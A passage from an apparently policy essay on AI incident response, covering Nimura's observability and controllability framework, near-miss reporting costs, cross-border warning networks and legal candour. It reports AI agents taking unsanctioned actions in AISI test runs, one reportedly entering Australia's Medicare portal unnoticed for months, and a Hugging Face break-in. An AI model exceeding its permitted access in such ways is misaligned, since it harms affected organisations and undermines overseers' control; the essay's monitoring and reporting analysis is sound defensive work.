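J-AISI has thought more about the systems themselves. *AI-IRS* (Nimura, 2026), a presentation from May, describes J-AISI's AI Incident Response System, a framework that supplements NIST's standard guidelines for cyber incidents. Kazuaki Nimura works for both J-AISI and its host, IPA, which may be why he starts from ordinary incident response. He argues that tests before release can't fully predict an AI system's behaviour, because it also depends on the users, data and tools the system encounters in operation. He concludes that an organisation should test how well it would cope when the system goes wrong.

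His framework measures this in two ways:

- *Observability* is how quickly staff can tell that something has gone wrong, and in which part of the system. It corresponds to detection and analysis in NIST's guidelines.
- *Controllability* is whether they can stop only that part, with people taking over its work. It corresponds to containment and recovery.

AISI did poorly on the first measure in July, when it took up to three days to notice the incident. On the second, it stopped everything at once. That was sensible for a set of tests, where a false alarm wastes a few days' work, but a water supplier that shut down all its software whenever one agent misbehaved would soon switch off the alarm to avoid the shutdowns.

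Nimura recommends recreating real incidents to see whether an organisation's defences would now catch them. AISI is well placed to try this because it could run its new monitoring on the July transcripts and measure how long it takes to raise an alarm.

Nimura also wants organisations to describe their AI systems in a common format, agree on how to contain and recover from an incident, and share early signs of trouble through a warning network. With a common list of components, the NCSC could see which other companies use the same model as a victim. The worst delay in the invented incident was a phone call, but the framework offers less on how people inside an organisation should prepare. Nimura notes that the document behind it doesn't specifically describe organisational readiness.

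A warning network would also have to cross borders. Telecompaper reports that the British government wants to restrict international sharing under the Bill to the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the Five Eyes countries. This would exclude Japan and Singapore, though both have institutes that work with AISI. If the restriction covers reports of AI incidents, J-AISI would have to learn of those incidents some other way.

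### Cost, duplication and candour

Reporting takes time, and near-misses could produce a great many reports. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. A laboratory with the same rate and 10,000 runs a week (an invented number) would have about 820 to report each week, and someone at AISI or the NCSC would have to read them. AISI's conditions were unusually permissive, so the true rate should be much lower, but near-misses are by definition more common than incidents. It would make sense to require an immediate report only when an agent has reached an outsider, and to accept a monthly summary of the rest.

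The same event can also lead to several reports. In the invented case, the British company writes to its regulator, while the developer may have to write to the White House and is encouraged to tell other American agencies. Each recipient may want different facts in a different form, just when the people who know those facts are busiest. Nimura's common format would reduce the work if the governments could agree to use it.

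Carla Baker, who handles policy at the security company Palo Alto Networks, told Muncaster that much will depend on which organisations the rules cover and how they define an incident. She warned against heavy-handed regulation, and said reporting rules achieve little if nobody is watching the agents. She said an OpenAI agent got into Australia's Medicare portal and that it took months for anyone to detect and disclose it. The Bill's 24-hour reporting period starts when an organisation becomes aware of an incident, so a company that doesn't monitor its agents has nothing to report. Rules on monitoring would have to come before the reporting rules, or at the same time.

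The hardest objection is that people write less freely when a report can be used against them. AISI published an account full of unflattering details about eight days after the alarm, but no regulator was going to fine it. By contrast, California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face break-in, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Whatever the merits of the case, developers' lawyers will probably consider it before they approve incident reports.

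Britain could require companies to report real incidents to a regulator, but let them tell AISI and the NCSC about near-misses in confidence. Developers would then have less to fear from describing a mistake that hurt nobody, although an American court could still demand the same documents. The NCSC already has a similar understanding with the data protection regulator about victims of ordinary cyber attacks.
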